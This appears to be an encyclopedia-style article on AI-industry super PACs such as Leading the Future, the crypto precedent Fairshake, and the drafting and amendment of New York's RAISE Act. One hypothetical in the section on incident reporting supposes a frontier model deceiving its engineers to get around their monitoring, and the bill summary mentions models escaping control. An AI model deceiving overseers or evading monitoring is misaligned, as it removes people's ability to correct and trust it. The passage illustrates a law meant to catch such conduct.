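# Industry super PACs and AI safety legislators in the United States, 2025 to 2026

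## Super PACs, the crypto industry's example and effective altruism before 2025

Investors and executives in the artificial intelligence (AI) industry founded Leading the Future, a network of American political committees, in August 2025. The network favours light, national rules for AI and spends money to elect candidates who agree and defeat those who don't. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Bores was running for Congress and lost the Democratic primary in June 2026. The campaign against him linked him to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has paid for much of the research and advocacy on catastrophic risks from AI. Public First, a rival network with money from the AI company Anthropic, backs candidates who want safeguards.

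The crypto industry had used the network's method in 2024, before the network existed. The network's line of attack, the effective altruist connection, went back to a 2022 political fund whose main donor later went to prison for fraud.

### What a super PAC may do

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as it gives nothing to candidates. The ban covers contributions "whether direct, in-kind or via coordinated communications", according to *Registering as a Super PAC* from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law. An ordinary political action committee (PAC), by contrast, may give a candidate up to $5,000 per election but can take no more than $5,000 a year from any one person.

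Super PACs came out of two court rulings in 2010. In Citizens United v. FEC, the Supreme Court held that corporations and unions could use their own treasuries to make independent expenditures. An independent expenditure pays for a message that urges voters to elect or defeat a named candidate and is not coordinated with any candidate or party. The justices reasoned that such spending carries no risk of corruption. In SpeechNow.org v. FEC, a federal appeals court concluded that the government therefore has no ground for limiting donations to groups that make only independent expenditures. Super PACs' exemption from donation limits depends on this absence of coordination, as the Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024) explains.

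In practice the separation is weak. Candidates may ask donors to give up to $5,000 each to a super PAC. Campaigns and super PACs often share consultants, and some campaigns post messages on their websites for outside groups to copy, a practice known as red-boxing. The FEC has also let candidates coordinate with super PACs on paid door-to-door canvassing. The Campaign Legal Center's *From Dysfunctional to Destructive* (2025) counts that decision among the agency's worst.

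Super PACs must name their donors in regular public filings. "Social welfare" nonprofits, called 501(c)(4)s after a section of the tax code, mostly need not. They may make independent expenditures as long as electing candidates is not their main activity, and they must report those expenditures within two days once they reach $10,000, according to the FEC's *48-hour reports for independent expenditure filers*. The public therefore learns quickly that a nonprofit has spent money, but may not learn who provided it. In Ohio's 2012 Senate race, the Republican-aligned nonprofit Crossroads GPS reported more than $6 million of independent expenditures and no donors, because the FEC's rule then covered only people who had given for the particular expenditure in the report. A federal judge threw out that rule in 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *Donor Disclosure* (2018) already listed an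 easy way around the ruling: the nonprofit could give its money to a super PAC, which would buy the ads. The super PAC would then name the nonprofit as its donor, but not the people who funded the nonprofit.

Most dark money, meaning political money from groups that hide their donors, now goes through super PACs. Massoglia (2025), in *Dark Money Hit a Record High of $1.9 Billion*, found that in the 2024 cycle these groups reported only about $43 million of direct spending to the FEC and gave $1.3 billion to super PACs. Donors can also use timing to stay hidden until after a vote. In 2026, a new super PAC spent $6.5 million in the last weeks of a Kentucky House primary and did not have to reveal its funders until the vote was over. Petry (2026), in *Money in Politics Roundup*, describes this case alongside several others.

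### Why a primary is a cheap place to spend

Most seats in the House of Representatives are safe for one party, so the primary, in which a party picks its candidate, decides who goes to Congress. Sherman's *87% Of U.S. House Elections Already Determined In Primaries* (2024), written for Unite America, counted 380 such seats, decided by 18.1 million people, or about 7 percent of eligible voters. In 169 of those seats, the eventual member had no primary opponent. Unite America has an interest in these figures because it campaigns to change the primary system, but other counts are similar. OPB's *Only a fraction of House seats are competitive* (2026) put the share of safe seats above 90 percent for 2026 and attributed this to the redrawing of district maps in the middle of the decade.

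The 18.1 million voters average about 48,000 for each of the 380 seats, so a fund that puts $2 million into one such race spends about $40 per voter. The same sum would amount to very little per voter in a statewide general election. Independents made up 39 percent of the voting-age population in 2024 but 11 percent of these decisive primary voters, according to Cerrone's *Primary Voters Elect Most of Congress. They're Not Like Most Americans* (2026). New York, where Bores ran, lets only a party's registered members vote in its primary. Robert Boatright, a political scientist who studies primaries, warned in Axios' *Supreme Court supercharges the death of competitive districts* (2026) that the winner of a safe seat may be someone "beholden to some special interest" without broad support in the district.

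Field experiments also suggest that campaign money works better in primaries. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) pooled 40 field experiments and added nine of their own. Their best estimate of the effect of mail, phone calls and canvassing on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero, but they did find effects in primaries and ballot measures. They attribute the difference to party labels. In a general election, the labels give voters most of the information they want, so another leaflet adds little. Candidates in a primary share the same label, so a leaflet may be all a voter ever learns about one of them.

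The experiments include few tests of television and online advertising, where super PACs spend much of their money. Persuasion early in a race may also fade before election day, even in a primary.

### Fairshake in 2024

FTX, one of the largest crypto exchanges, collapsed just before the 2022 midterm elections. According to Fortune (2024), crypto bills in Congress stalled from then on, as many Democrats began to see the industry as a danger to consumers. The industry responded by creating Fairshake, a super PAC with two affiliates, Defend American Jobs for Republican races and Protect Progress for Democratic ones. Its biggest donors were the exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which later helped found Leading the Future. By May 2024, crypto-backed super PACs had raised more than $102 million, the third-largest total of the election,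 and over half of it came directly from companies, according to Public Citizen's *Cryptobros United* (2024).

Fairshake began by making an example of Katie Porter, a California congresswoman who was running for the Senate. In February 2024 it spent $10 million attacking her integrity. Porter had voted against bills that the crypto industry wanted and looked like a future ally of Elizabeth Warren, the industry's fiercest critic in the Senate. She came third in the primary with about 15 percent of the vote, roughly half the share of each of the two candidates who advanced. Given that gap, she might well have lost without Fairshake's spending, but the result still served as a warning to other politicians.

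The larger target was Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, where crypto bills had stalled. Fairshake's network spent about $40 million supporting his Republican opponent, Bernie Moreno. The ads praised Moreno's family and his views on energy, and almost none were about crypto. BNN Bloomberg's *Crypto's Political Money Cannon Still Has Millions to Deploy* (2024) found the same pattern across Fairshake's campaigns. Presumably few Ohio voters had a view on digital assets, and an ad that named the sponsor's interest would have prompted them to form one. By 2026, Petry writes, both the crypto and the AI super PACs routinely ran ads unrelated to their sponsors' business.

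Brown lost by under four points, in a state that Donald Trump carried by eleven.

In its other races, Fairshake backed candidates of both parties, many of whom were likely to win anyway. It spent about $10 million each on two Democrats running for the Senate, Ruben Gallego in Arizona and Elissa Slotkin in Michigan. *The Crypto Industry Could Decide the Fate of the Senate* (Moore, 2024) reported that by late September the crypto super PACs had spent $120 million, more than any other outside group except the main super PACs for Trump and Kamala Harris. Supporting likely winners builds goodwill on both sides of Congress, but the resulting record of victories is weak evidence that the spending persuaded anyone. Some of the spending also caused conflict within the coalition. The investor Ron Conway, a Fairshake donor who wanted Brown's seat to stay Democratic, emailed the other backers that the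 Ohio decision was "short sighted and stupid" and said he would stop giving.

In July 2025 Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the first federal law for stablecoins, which are crypto tokens that an issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually a dollar. Eighteen Senate Democrats had voted for it, including Gallego and Slotkin. The same month, the House passed the Clarity Act, which the industry wanted more. That bill would settle which regulator oversees which kind of crypto asset. A procedural vote to advance it in the Senate failed on 15 September 2026, a "major setback" for the industry according to PYMNTS's *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously. What About Wall Street?* (2026).

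The spending probably helped the GENIUS Act pass, but it is hard to say how much. The House had already passed a broad crypto bill in May 2024 with 71 Democratic votes, after Porter's defeat but before Fairshake had spent most of its money. Trump had also taken up the industry's cause by then (Fortune, 2024). Republicans won 53 Senate seats in November, so Brown would have lost the committee chair even if he had won in Ohio.

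The money may well have had most of its effect through deterrence, since a senator who had watched Porter and Brown lose had a reason to avoid becoming the next example. Roll-call votes can't show this effect, because a legislator who keeps quiet out of fear votes the same way as one who never cared much about crypto.

### Effective altruism and AI safety

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. It developed around 2010, largely among philosophers at Oxford such as William MacAskill and Toby Ord and among American charity analysts at GiveWell, an organisation that ranks charities by how much good a dollar does. Early on, it advised people to give a tenth of their income to whatever saves the most lives, such as malaria nets. Some followers chose highly paid careers so they could give most of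 their pay away, which the movement called "earning to give". Many effective altruists still work on global health or the welfare of farm animals and have little to do with AI.

Effective altruists came to focus on AI by reasoning that if future people count as much as those alive now, preventing a catastrophe that would end humanity could outweigh almost any other good deed. Several of the movement's thinkers came to see advanced AI as the most likely cause of such a catastrophe. In a 2020 book, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at one in ten. Few other donors took the idea seriously at the time, so a small number of believers paid for most of the field. The largest was Open Philanthropy, which spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in late 2025. It has put hundreds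 of millions of dollars into technical research, university centres, policy groups and fellowships that place AI specialists in government offices. As a result, many people who work on AI safety have at some point received a salary or grant funded by effective altruists, whether or not they share the philosophy.

### Protect Our Future

Sam Bankman-Fried was the movement's most famous case of earning to give. He was a student when MacAskill suggested the idea to him, and by 2022 he was the billionaire founder of FTX. His foundation gave grants for AI safety and pandemic prevention, and FTX put about $500 million into Anthropic. He also funded Protect Our Future, a super PAC whose stated purpose was pandemic prevention. It started in January 2022 with $10 million, and by June he had given it more than $23 million. It spent at least $24 million that year, all in Democratic primaries.

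Protect Our Future spent most of that money supporting candidates with good prospects, such as Lucy McBath in Georgia and Shontel Brown in Ohio, much as Fairshake later would. The exception was Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate for a new House seat in Oregon. Flynn came from the effective altruist world and had worked as a researcher on AI policy and pandemic preparedness. The fund spent around $10 million on the race, an extraordinary sum for a newcomer in a House primary, and the spending soon became the focus of attention. An opponent accused the fund of illegally coordinating with Flynn's campaign, which the fund denied. The campaign's website had carried red-boxed language that turned up in the fund's ads. Despite the spending and the small primary electorate, Flynn finished second in May 2022 with about 18 percent, half the share of the winner, Andrea Salinas.

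The fund always denied that it served Bankman-Fried's business, but there were reasons for suspicion. At least eight of its candidates also had support from Web3 Forward, a crypto industry committee, and several had praised crypto in public. This overlap proves little without knowing how many Democrats in safe seats were friendly to crypto anyway. But even when a donor's motives are pure, the politicians who receive the support are grateful and know what business the donor is in.

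FTX collapsed in November 2022, with billions of dollars of its customers' money missing. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison the following March. Public Citizen notes that prosecutors had also accused him of steering tens of millions of dollars in illegal contributions to both parties, but later dropped that charge. Nishad Singh, the FTX executive who had given Protect Our Future $1 million, pleaded guilty to a campaign finance conspiracy and other crimes.

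None of this had any bearing on whether AI is dangerous. But Bankman-Fried was now the only effective altruist that people who had never read Ord or MacAskill could name, and he had spent a fortune trying to get another elected to Congress. The makers of the 2025 ads against Bores only had to show Bankman-Fried's picture to remind viewers of this.

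## The RAISE Act, from bill to law in 2025

In 2025 Alex Bores represented the East Side of Manhattan in the New York State Assembly. He had a master's degree in computer science and had worked at Palantir, which sells data analysis software to governments and companies. That March he and Andrew Gounardes, a state senator from Brooklyn, introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in their respective chambers. National Law Review's *The Coming Battle Over New York's RAISE Act* (2025) credits Bores with crafting the bill. The New York State Assembly's *A06453 Summary* lists Micah Lasher, who later ran against Bores for Congress, as the first co-sponsor.

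California's legislature passed a similar bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after a large lobbying campaign by the tech industry. Bores said he had narrowed and simplified his version, according to Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmakers make final push for AI regulations*, but the industry still opposed it.

### What the sponsors cut before the vote

The March text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have given the largest AI developers four main duties: to write and follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, report serious incidents, and not punish employees who warned of serious risks.

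By June the sponsors had dropped the audits and the employee protections from the bill. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) reports that the audits had raised concerns about cost and effectiveness, and that Bores's office believed New York's labour law already covered most of the conduct in the employee section. Within days of the vote, an expert group advising California recommended third-party audits.

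The June version also capped fines at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The March text had set the maximums at 5 percent and 15 percent of what a developer had spent on computing power to train its frontier models. For a developer that had spent $1 billion, the change lowered the maximum first fine from $50 million to $10 million. It raised the maximums for developers that had spent less than $200 million.

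The sponsors also rewrote the passage on harm that other people cause with a developer's model. Under the March text, such harm counted against the developer if its activities made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". Under the June text, it counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

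### The version the legislature passed

Both chambers passed the bill on 12 June 2025. The Senate voted 58 to 1, with Senator Cooney opposed, according to the transcript in the New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2025). The Assembly voted 119 to 22. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a close reading by a supporter of the bill, reports that Assembly Democrats voted 95 to 0 and Republicans 24 to 22.

The text they passed, which the New York State Senate printed as bill 6953-B, applied to "large developers", meaning those that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train such models. A frontier model was one trained with more than 10^26 computational operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Smaller models also qualified if a developer had spent more than $5 million producing them by distillation, which means training a small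 model on the outputs of a large one. The bill exempted universities doing academic research. MultiState expected it to cover OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and few others.

The bill targeted "critical harm", defined as "the death or serious injury of one hundred or more people" or at least $1 billion of damage to money or property. The harm counted only if a large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model caused or materially enabled it. It also had to result either from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting with no meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it. In the Assembly debate, a Republican member asked whether a model that brought down a plane with 87 passengers would fall outside the definition. Bores replied that existing law already covered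 liability after such an event, and that his bill only set out which extreme cases developers had to plan for.

Before releasing a frontier model, a developer had to put a written safety and security protocol into effect. The protocol had to describe the developer's protections against critical harm, its cybersecurity and its testing, including tests of whether the model could escape its developer's or user's control. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions for things like trade secrets, and give the state's attorney general a nearly complete copy on request. It also had to keep its test results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests.

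Besides disclosure, the bill required developers to put appropriate safeguards in place against an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and it banned them from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create such a risk. It did not define "unreasonable". In practice, the attorney general would have decided when to sue, and a court would have decided the case.

Developers also had to report "safety incidents" within 72 hours. These included a model acting without a user's request, the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which are enough to run a copy), a critical failure of safety controls, and unauthorised use. Each counted only if it was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The attorney general could seek fines and court orders, but private citizens gained no right to sue.

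### The arguments over the bill

The sponsors argued that the bill turned existing promises into law. Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, compared the bill to requiring seatbelts and airbags. Many large AI companies had already agreed to write safety plans, but nothing obliged them to keep doing so, and a company that dropped its plan might gain an advantage over the others. Bores also noted that the companies had volunteered for many of these measures under the Biden administration.

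Gounardes overstated the danger on the Senate floor, telling his colleagues that the technology was "fully capable" of creating chemical and biological weapons "right now". His press release that day quoted OpenAI's more modest finding that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat and was close to being able to help novices.

Nine signatories, mostly trade associations and free-market groups, had opposed the bill in May in the R Street Institute's *Multi association letter RAISE Act* (2025). They were responding to an earlier text that included audits and open-ended fines, but several of the groups still opposed the bill after its sponsors narrowed it.

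Their broadest objection was to state regulation itself. A company trains a model once and offers it everywhere, so it can't easily build a separate version for New York. The bill covered any frontier model "operating in whole or in part" in the state, and MultiState thought this would create a de facto national standard. If other states followed with their own definitions and deadlines, developers would have to satisfy all of them, and the strictest legislature would in effect set policy for the whole country. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, listed this "patchwork" first among its complaints in *Gov. Hochul Should VETO the RAISE Act*. Bores agreed in the Assembly debate that a federal law would be preferable, but none existed, and Republicans in Congress were then trying to ban state regulation of AI for ten years.

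*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, gave the opponents' best-known estimate, that complying would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, or roughly one full-time employee. Bores repeatedly cited the one-employee figure in the debate as proof that the burden was small. Neither side should have relied on the estimate much, because it was a guess generated by language models from the text of the bill. Still, for a company that spends over $100 million on training, even several times that much paperwork would be a minor expense.

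The ban on deployment could have cost far more. A developer that didn't know what level of risk the state would tolerate might hold back a valuable model for months for fear of a lawsuit. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the undefined standard gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion". The term "unreasonable risk" does leave a lot to judgement. Similar terms elsewhere in American law do too, but courts have long applied those to cars and medicines and have almost no practice applying them to AI models.

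The ban also strengthened the complaint about misuse by others. Developers of open models publish the weights, so anyone can download them, remove the safeguards and use the models privately. The AI Alliance, an association that promotes open-source AI, argued that these developers can't foresee or prevent what strangers do with their models, and that the bill would make open development impossible in New York. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025) also objected to liability for what third parties do. It further objected to a clause, removed before the bill passed, that voided contracts shifting liability to customers.

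The June text answered part of the first. It included the three conditions described above, let a developer argue in court that someone else was responsible, and created no new right for victims to sue. But a developer of open models still had to decide whether publishing the weights created an unreasonable risk, since it could never take them back. If a model was dangerous enough, the developer might have had to conclude that it should not publish the weights, which was presumably what the sponsors intended.

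NetChoice's *NY RAISE Act Veto Request* (2025) warned of damage to the nation's technological progress. In American AI policy, that worry is largely about China. If Chinese developers keep releasing models while American ones wait for tests and legal advice, the United States could lose its lead, and the world would depend on models whose makers had followed no such rules. The strength of this argument depends on how long the bill would have delayed releases. Writing and publishing a plan would hardly have slowed a large company, but a ban that a court read broadly might have. The bill also applied to foreign developers whose models operated in New York, although the state would have had trouble collecting fines from companies in China.

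NetChoice also argued in its letter that forcing AI companies to describe how they would reduce critical harm violated the First Amendment. In 2024, a federal appeals court had found that a California law compelled speech by making businesses give opinions on the potential harms of their own websites, and NetChoice argued that the RAISE Act compelled speech in the same way.

### How Hochul rewrote the bill

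New York's governor has unusual power over a bill that has already passed. By custom, the legislature waits to send her the bill until she asks for it, and she can sign it on the condition that the legislature later passes a second bill, called a chapter amendment, with the changes she wants. According to MultiState, Governor Kathy Hochul has done this with about one in seven bills.

Governor Kathy Hochul received the RAISE Act on 9 December 2025. California had already enacted a milder law, SB 53, and Hochul proposed replacing nearly all of the New York bill's text with California's wording. Tech lobbyists had argued for such uniformity, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Her stated reason was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to her memo as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency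 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The sponsors rejected Hochul's first offer and won some things back. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) lists their gains as a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents (California allows 15 days), a duty to report incidents that a company reasonably believes have happened, more detailed safety plans, and a new state office for AI. The sponsors lost the ban on deploying unsafe models and the test based on spending. The new test is based on revenue, so it leaves out well-funded start-ups that sell little. It also leaves out some Chinese developers, which is awkward for anyone who opposed the bill because of competition with China.

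Hochul signed the June text on 19 December, eight days after President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. The changes came in a second bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The Senate passed it 58 to 1 on 28 January, the Assembly followed on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The original act was due to take effect on 19 March, as Alston & Bird noted, so the stricter version was nominally in force for eight days.

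| | Passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | More than $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | More than $500 million in yearly revenue, including affiliates; some duties also for smaller developers |
| Models | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost, or distilled from such a model for more than $5 million | More than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning |
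| Harm | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Dangerous models | No deployment at "unreasonable risk" | No ban; the developer must follow its own published plan |
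| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Enforcement | Attorney general, through fines and court orders | Attorney general, through fines; a new office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports and writes rules |
| Takes effect | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2027 |

In mid-2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) still gave 1 January 2027 as the starting date.

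The amended law is weaker overall but stronger in some respects. Its threshold for deaths and injuries is lower, and it also covers cases in which a model evades its developer's control. Large developers must assess the risks of models they use only internally, send summaries to the new office, normally every three months, and fund the office through fees. However, most kinds of incident now count only after someone has been hurt.

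### A serious incident on a Monday

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue has spent $300 million training a model using more than 10^26 operations. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, its engineers discover that the model has been deceiving them during ordinary internal work to get around their monitoring. Nobody has been hurt, but this deception clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe.

Under the June version, the company has until 9 a.m. on Thursday to notify the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. It must give the date, the reason the event qualifies and a short description. If it doesn't report the event, it risks a fine of up to $10 million, or $30 million if it has broken the law before. It also has to consider whether it can keep using the model, because the June definition of "deploy" included a developer's own use, except for purposes such as training and testing.

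Under the amended version, the deadline is also Thursday at 9 a.m., and the report goes to the new office. If the company finds an imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert the police or another suitable agency within 24 hours, by Tuesday morning. The maximum fine for failing to report is $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation. The company may keep using the model unless its own safety plan rules that out. California's 15-day deadline would fall on the Tuesday of the week after next.

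If the engineers instead discover that someone has stolen the model's weights, the June version requires a report by Thursday, provided the theft is evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended version requires no report until the theft has led to death, injury or another qualifying harm, and by then the thief may have had the model for months. When his bill passed the Senate, Gounardes had used a stolen model as an example of what companies would have to disclose.

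Under the amended law, a company with a model above the computing threshold but revenue below $500 million has the same reporting deadlines as large developers. But the clause on fines for missed reports covers only large developers, so the attorney general could not use it against such a company.

### How the two sides received the final law

Gounardes called the RAISE Act the strongest AI safety law in the country, and his fellow sponsor Bores said they had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety", according to Route Fifty. In their joint press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), they said lobbyists and venture capitalists had spent millions trying to kill or weaken the bill.

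Part of the industry was also content. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents technology companies in New York City, welcomed the alignment with California as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy". Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that much of the final text copies California's law word for word, and that developers therefore do not yet face the extra burden predicted by supporters of preemption, a federal override of state laws. The patchwork objection could become stronger again if other states pass different rules. NetChoice's free speech objection still applies, because the amended law also makes companies publish their views on the dangers of their products.

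Leading the Future accepted the amended version but continued its campaign against Bores, whom it had already chosen as its first target.

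## How Leading the Future was founded and chose its first target

In the summer of 2025, while the RAISE Act awaited Governor Hochul's decision, the AI industry lost a fight in Congress over state regulation. The House had passed a bill that would bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Both OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had supported the idea, according to *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). The Senate removed the ban from the bill, with every Democrat and all but one Republican opposing the ban. States could therefore keep passing their own AI laws.

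Before Leading the Future launched, Collin McCune, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, held talks with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Lehane had earlier helped set up Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC. Leading the Future registered with the FEC on 15 August 2025, and its backers announced it later that month, putting its funding at $100 million. The backers included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the AI search company Perplexity, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Bores's former employer Palantir. Another was Ron Conway, the investor who had broken with Fairshake over the Ohio Senate race.

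The network said it would start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. New York's legislature had just passed the RAISE Act, and California's was about to pass SB 53.

### What the network said it wanted

Leading the Future promised in its press release to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or "enable China to gain global AI superiority", and the politicians behind them. Its two heads, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, told the Wall Street Journal that "a vast force" was trying to slow AI down and create a patchwork of rules. The Washington Post described a more ambitious goal, "to quash a philosophical debate" in the tech industry about whether AI might overpower humanity, according to excerpts in Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election*.

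The network wanted one national framework. That could mean a demanding federal law that replaces state laws, or a federal override that puts little in their place. The ten-year ban that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had supported was the second kind. Vlasto has since described something more substantial in an interview for CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). He called for a "broad, national, consistent framework" and denied that the network opposed state laws as such, citing its support for the final RAISE Act.

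Vlasto was vaguer about what the framework would contain. Speaking to Weigel (2025) for *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, he listed the protection of children and other users, privacy, intellectual property and help for workers as their jobs change. He did not list the catastrophic harms that the RAISE Act was written to address. A federal law that covered only the topics he listed but overrode state laws on catastrophic risk would have left that risk unregulated.

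### The two heads and the crypto connection

Vlasto is a Democrat who worked for Senator Chuck Schumer and for Andrew Cuomo when he was governor of New York. He kept his job as Fairshake's spokesman and media strategist while running Leading the Future. Moffatt is a Republican who directed Mitt Romney's digital campaign and co-founded Targeted Victory, a consulting firm whose clients include the Republican National Committee.

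Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* found other former Targeted Victory executives at the top of the network's nonprofit arm and at Andreessen Horowitz, where one of them lobbies on AI. The nonprofit's legal president, Jill Barclay, had been treasurer of a group that helped finance attacks on politicians sceptical of crypto. The nonprofit also sent candidates a questionnaire about AI policy. Stand With Crypto, which a Targeted Victory vice president ran, had scored candidates on their crypto positions, and Transformer suspected that the AI questionnaire would lead to similar scores.

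The resemblance to Fairshake was thus partly a matter of the same people doing the same work for a new client.

### The White House objects

Leading the Future annoyed the White House by giving to both parties, as NBC News reported in October 2025 and Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* recounts. The group shared major donors with President Trump, but one of its heads had worked for Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats. In September, the Brockmans had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC, the same amount they gave to Leading the Future.

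The quarrel was over helping Democrats, not over AI policy. When the network launched, the Wall Street Journal reported that its positions would mostly match those of David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, who also wanted light national rules. But a national law would normally need some Democratic votes in the Senate, so the industry had a reason to keep allies in both parties. Trump's political staff wanted Republicans to win the midterms, and any Democrat the network helped elect in a competitive seat would make that harder.

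In March 2026 Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, announced a separate group, Innovation Council Action, and a $100 million campaign for Trump's AI agenda. Sacks welcomed it. Almost three months later, Transformer could find no election spending by the group, and its YouTube video about the achievements of American AI companies had 15 views. In April, one of its officers had filed papers to dissolve it and withdrawn them 11 minutes later. A spokesperson told Transformer that earlier reports about the group's spending and structure were still accurate.

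### Four organisations

Leading the Future is the parent super PAC. It collects the largest donations and passes on much of the money. As of late April 2026, it had reported no independent expenditures of its own, according to Campaign Legal Center (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter election finance rules.

Two affiliated super PACs buy the advertising. American Mission, registered on 20 August 2025, supports Republicans, and Think Big, registered on 15 October, supports Democrats. Their mission statements are nearly identical except for the name of the party. With two committees, the same donors can pay for opposite appeals. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) found that Think Big praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Trump's movement, while American Mission praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

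This structure also lets donors support only one party's candidates. Conway gave $500,000 directly to Think Big, which avoided a repeat of the Ohio dispute, and a company apparently controlled by Lonsdale gave $250,000 to American Mission. Leading the Future also provided all the funding for American Mission Florida, a state-level offshoot that backed Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman running for governor.

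The fourth organisation, Build American AI, is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit and does not have to name its donors. It tries to persuade sitting members of Congress, while the super PACs try to change who is elected. It started in October 2025 with plans to spend at least $10 million on advertising by spring 2026, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Its executive director, Nathan Leamer, is another former Targeted Victory vice president. In November 2025 he announced a $10 million campaign for a "uniform national approach to AI", which would probably override some of the stricter state rules, according to Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen-Backed Super PAC Pours Millions Into Fighting State AI Regulations*.

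By February 2026 Build American AI said it had 500,000 supporters who were signing petitions and calling congressional offices. Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (2026) reported that the group had found them through online petitions and digital outreach, so the number is a better measure of its mailing list than of public enthusiasm. The group also paid lifestyle influencers to promote the American AI industry, Wired reported in May. In August it began defending data centres, first in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin.

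### How much money there was

News reports give different totals for the network's funds, all of which the network announced itself. It announced $100 million at its launch and told CNBC that it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. In April 2026 it gave a figure of more than $140 million for itself and its affiliates, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*.

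The parent super PAC had reported receiving much less, a total of $50 million according to a March 2026 Fox News story on the website of the radio station WFMD. Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, contributed another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, bringing the total to $75 million. The Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of big technology companies, cited the same total in June. The Brockmans contributed a third of the $75 million.

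Campaign Legal Center read the same filings and arrived at $125 million, listing $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz, $25 million from each of the firm's two founders, $25 million from the Brockmans and $100,000 from Perplexity. Koltai gave the same total in November 2026. Both probably counted the firm's $50 million twice, once under its own name and once under its founders' names. The match with the network's own figure of $125 million looks like a coincidence.

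The super PAC's cash fits the lower figure. By the end of March it had passed about $23 million to its affiliates and still held roughly $51 million, so it can't have taken in another $50 million. By Koltai's count the parent had later paid out about $52 million, and all the network's super PACs together had $34 million left in October, according to The Intercept's analysis as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Those amounts also fit the lower figure, because they mean the parent can't have taken in much more than $86 million by then.

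Pledges and money for the nonprofit presumably account for the gap between the filings and the $140 million. Build American AI had about $50 million in August, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). The Brockmans pledged another $25 million to Leading the Future for 2026, according to Attack of the Fanboy's account of a Wired interview, but in June The Tech Oversight Project still put their contributions at the original $25 million.

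Spending figures can also be misleading because they include transfers within the network. Of the $52 million that the parent paid out, $40 million went to its affiliates Think Big and American Mission, which received $20 million each. The two affiliates had reported about $9 million of independent expenditures by the end of April, and the network had spent more than $24 million on primaries by the end of June, by CNBC's count.

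### What OpenAI did and did not fund

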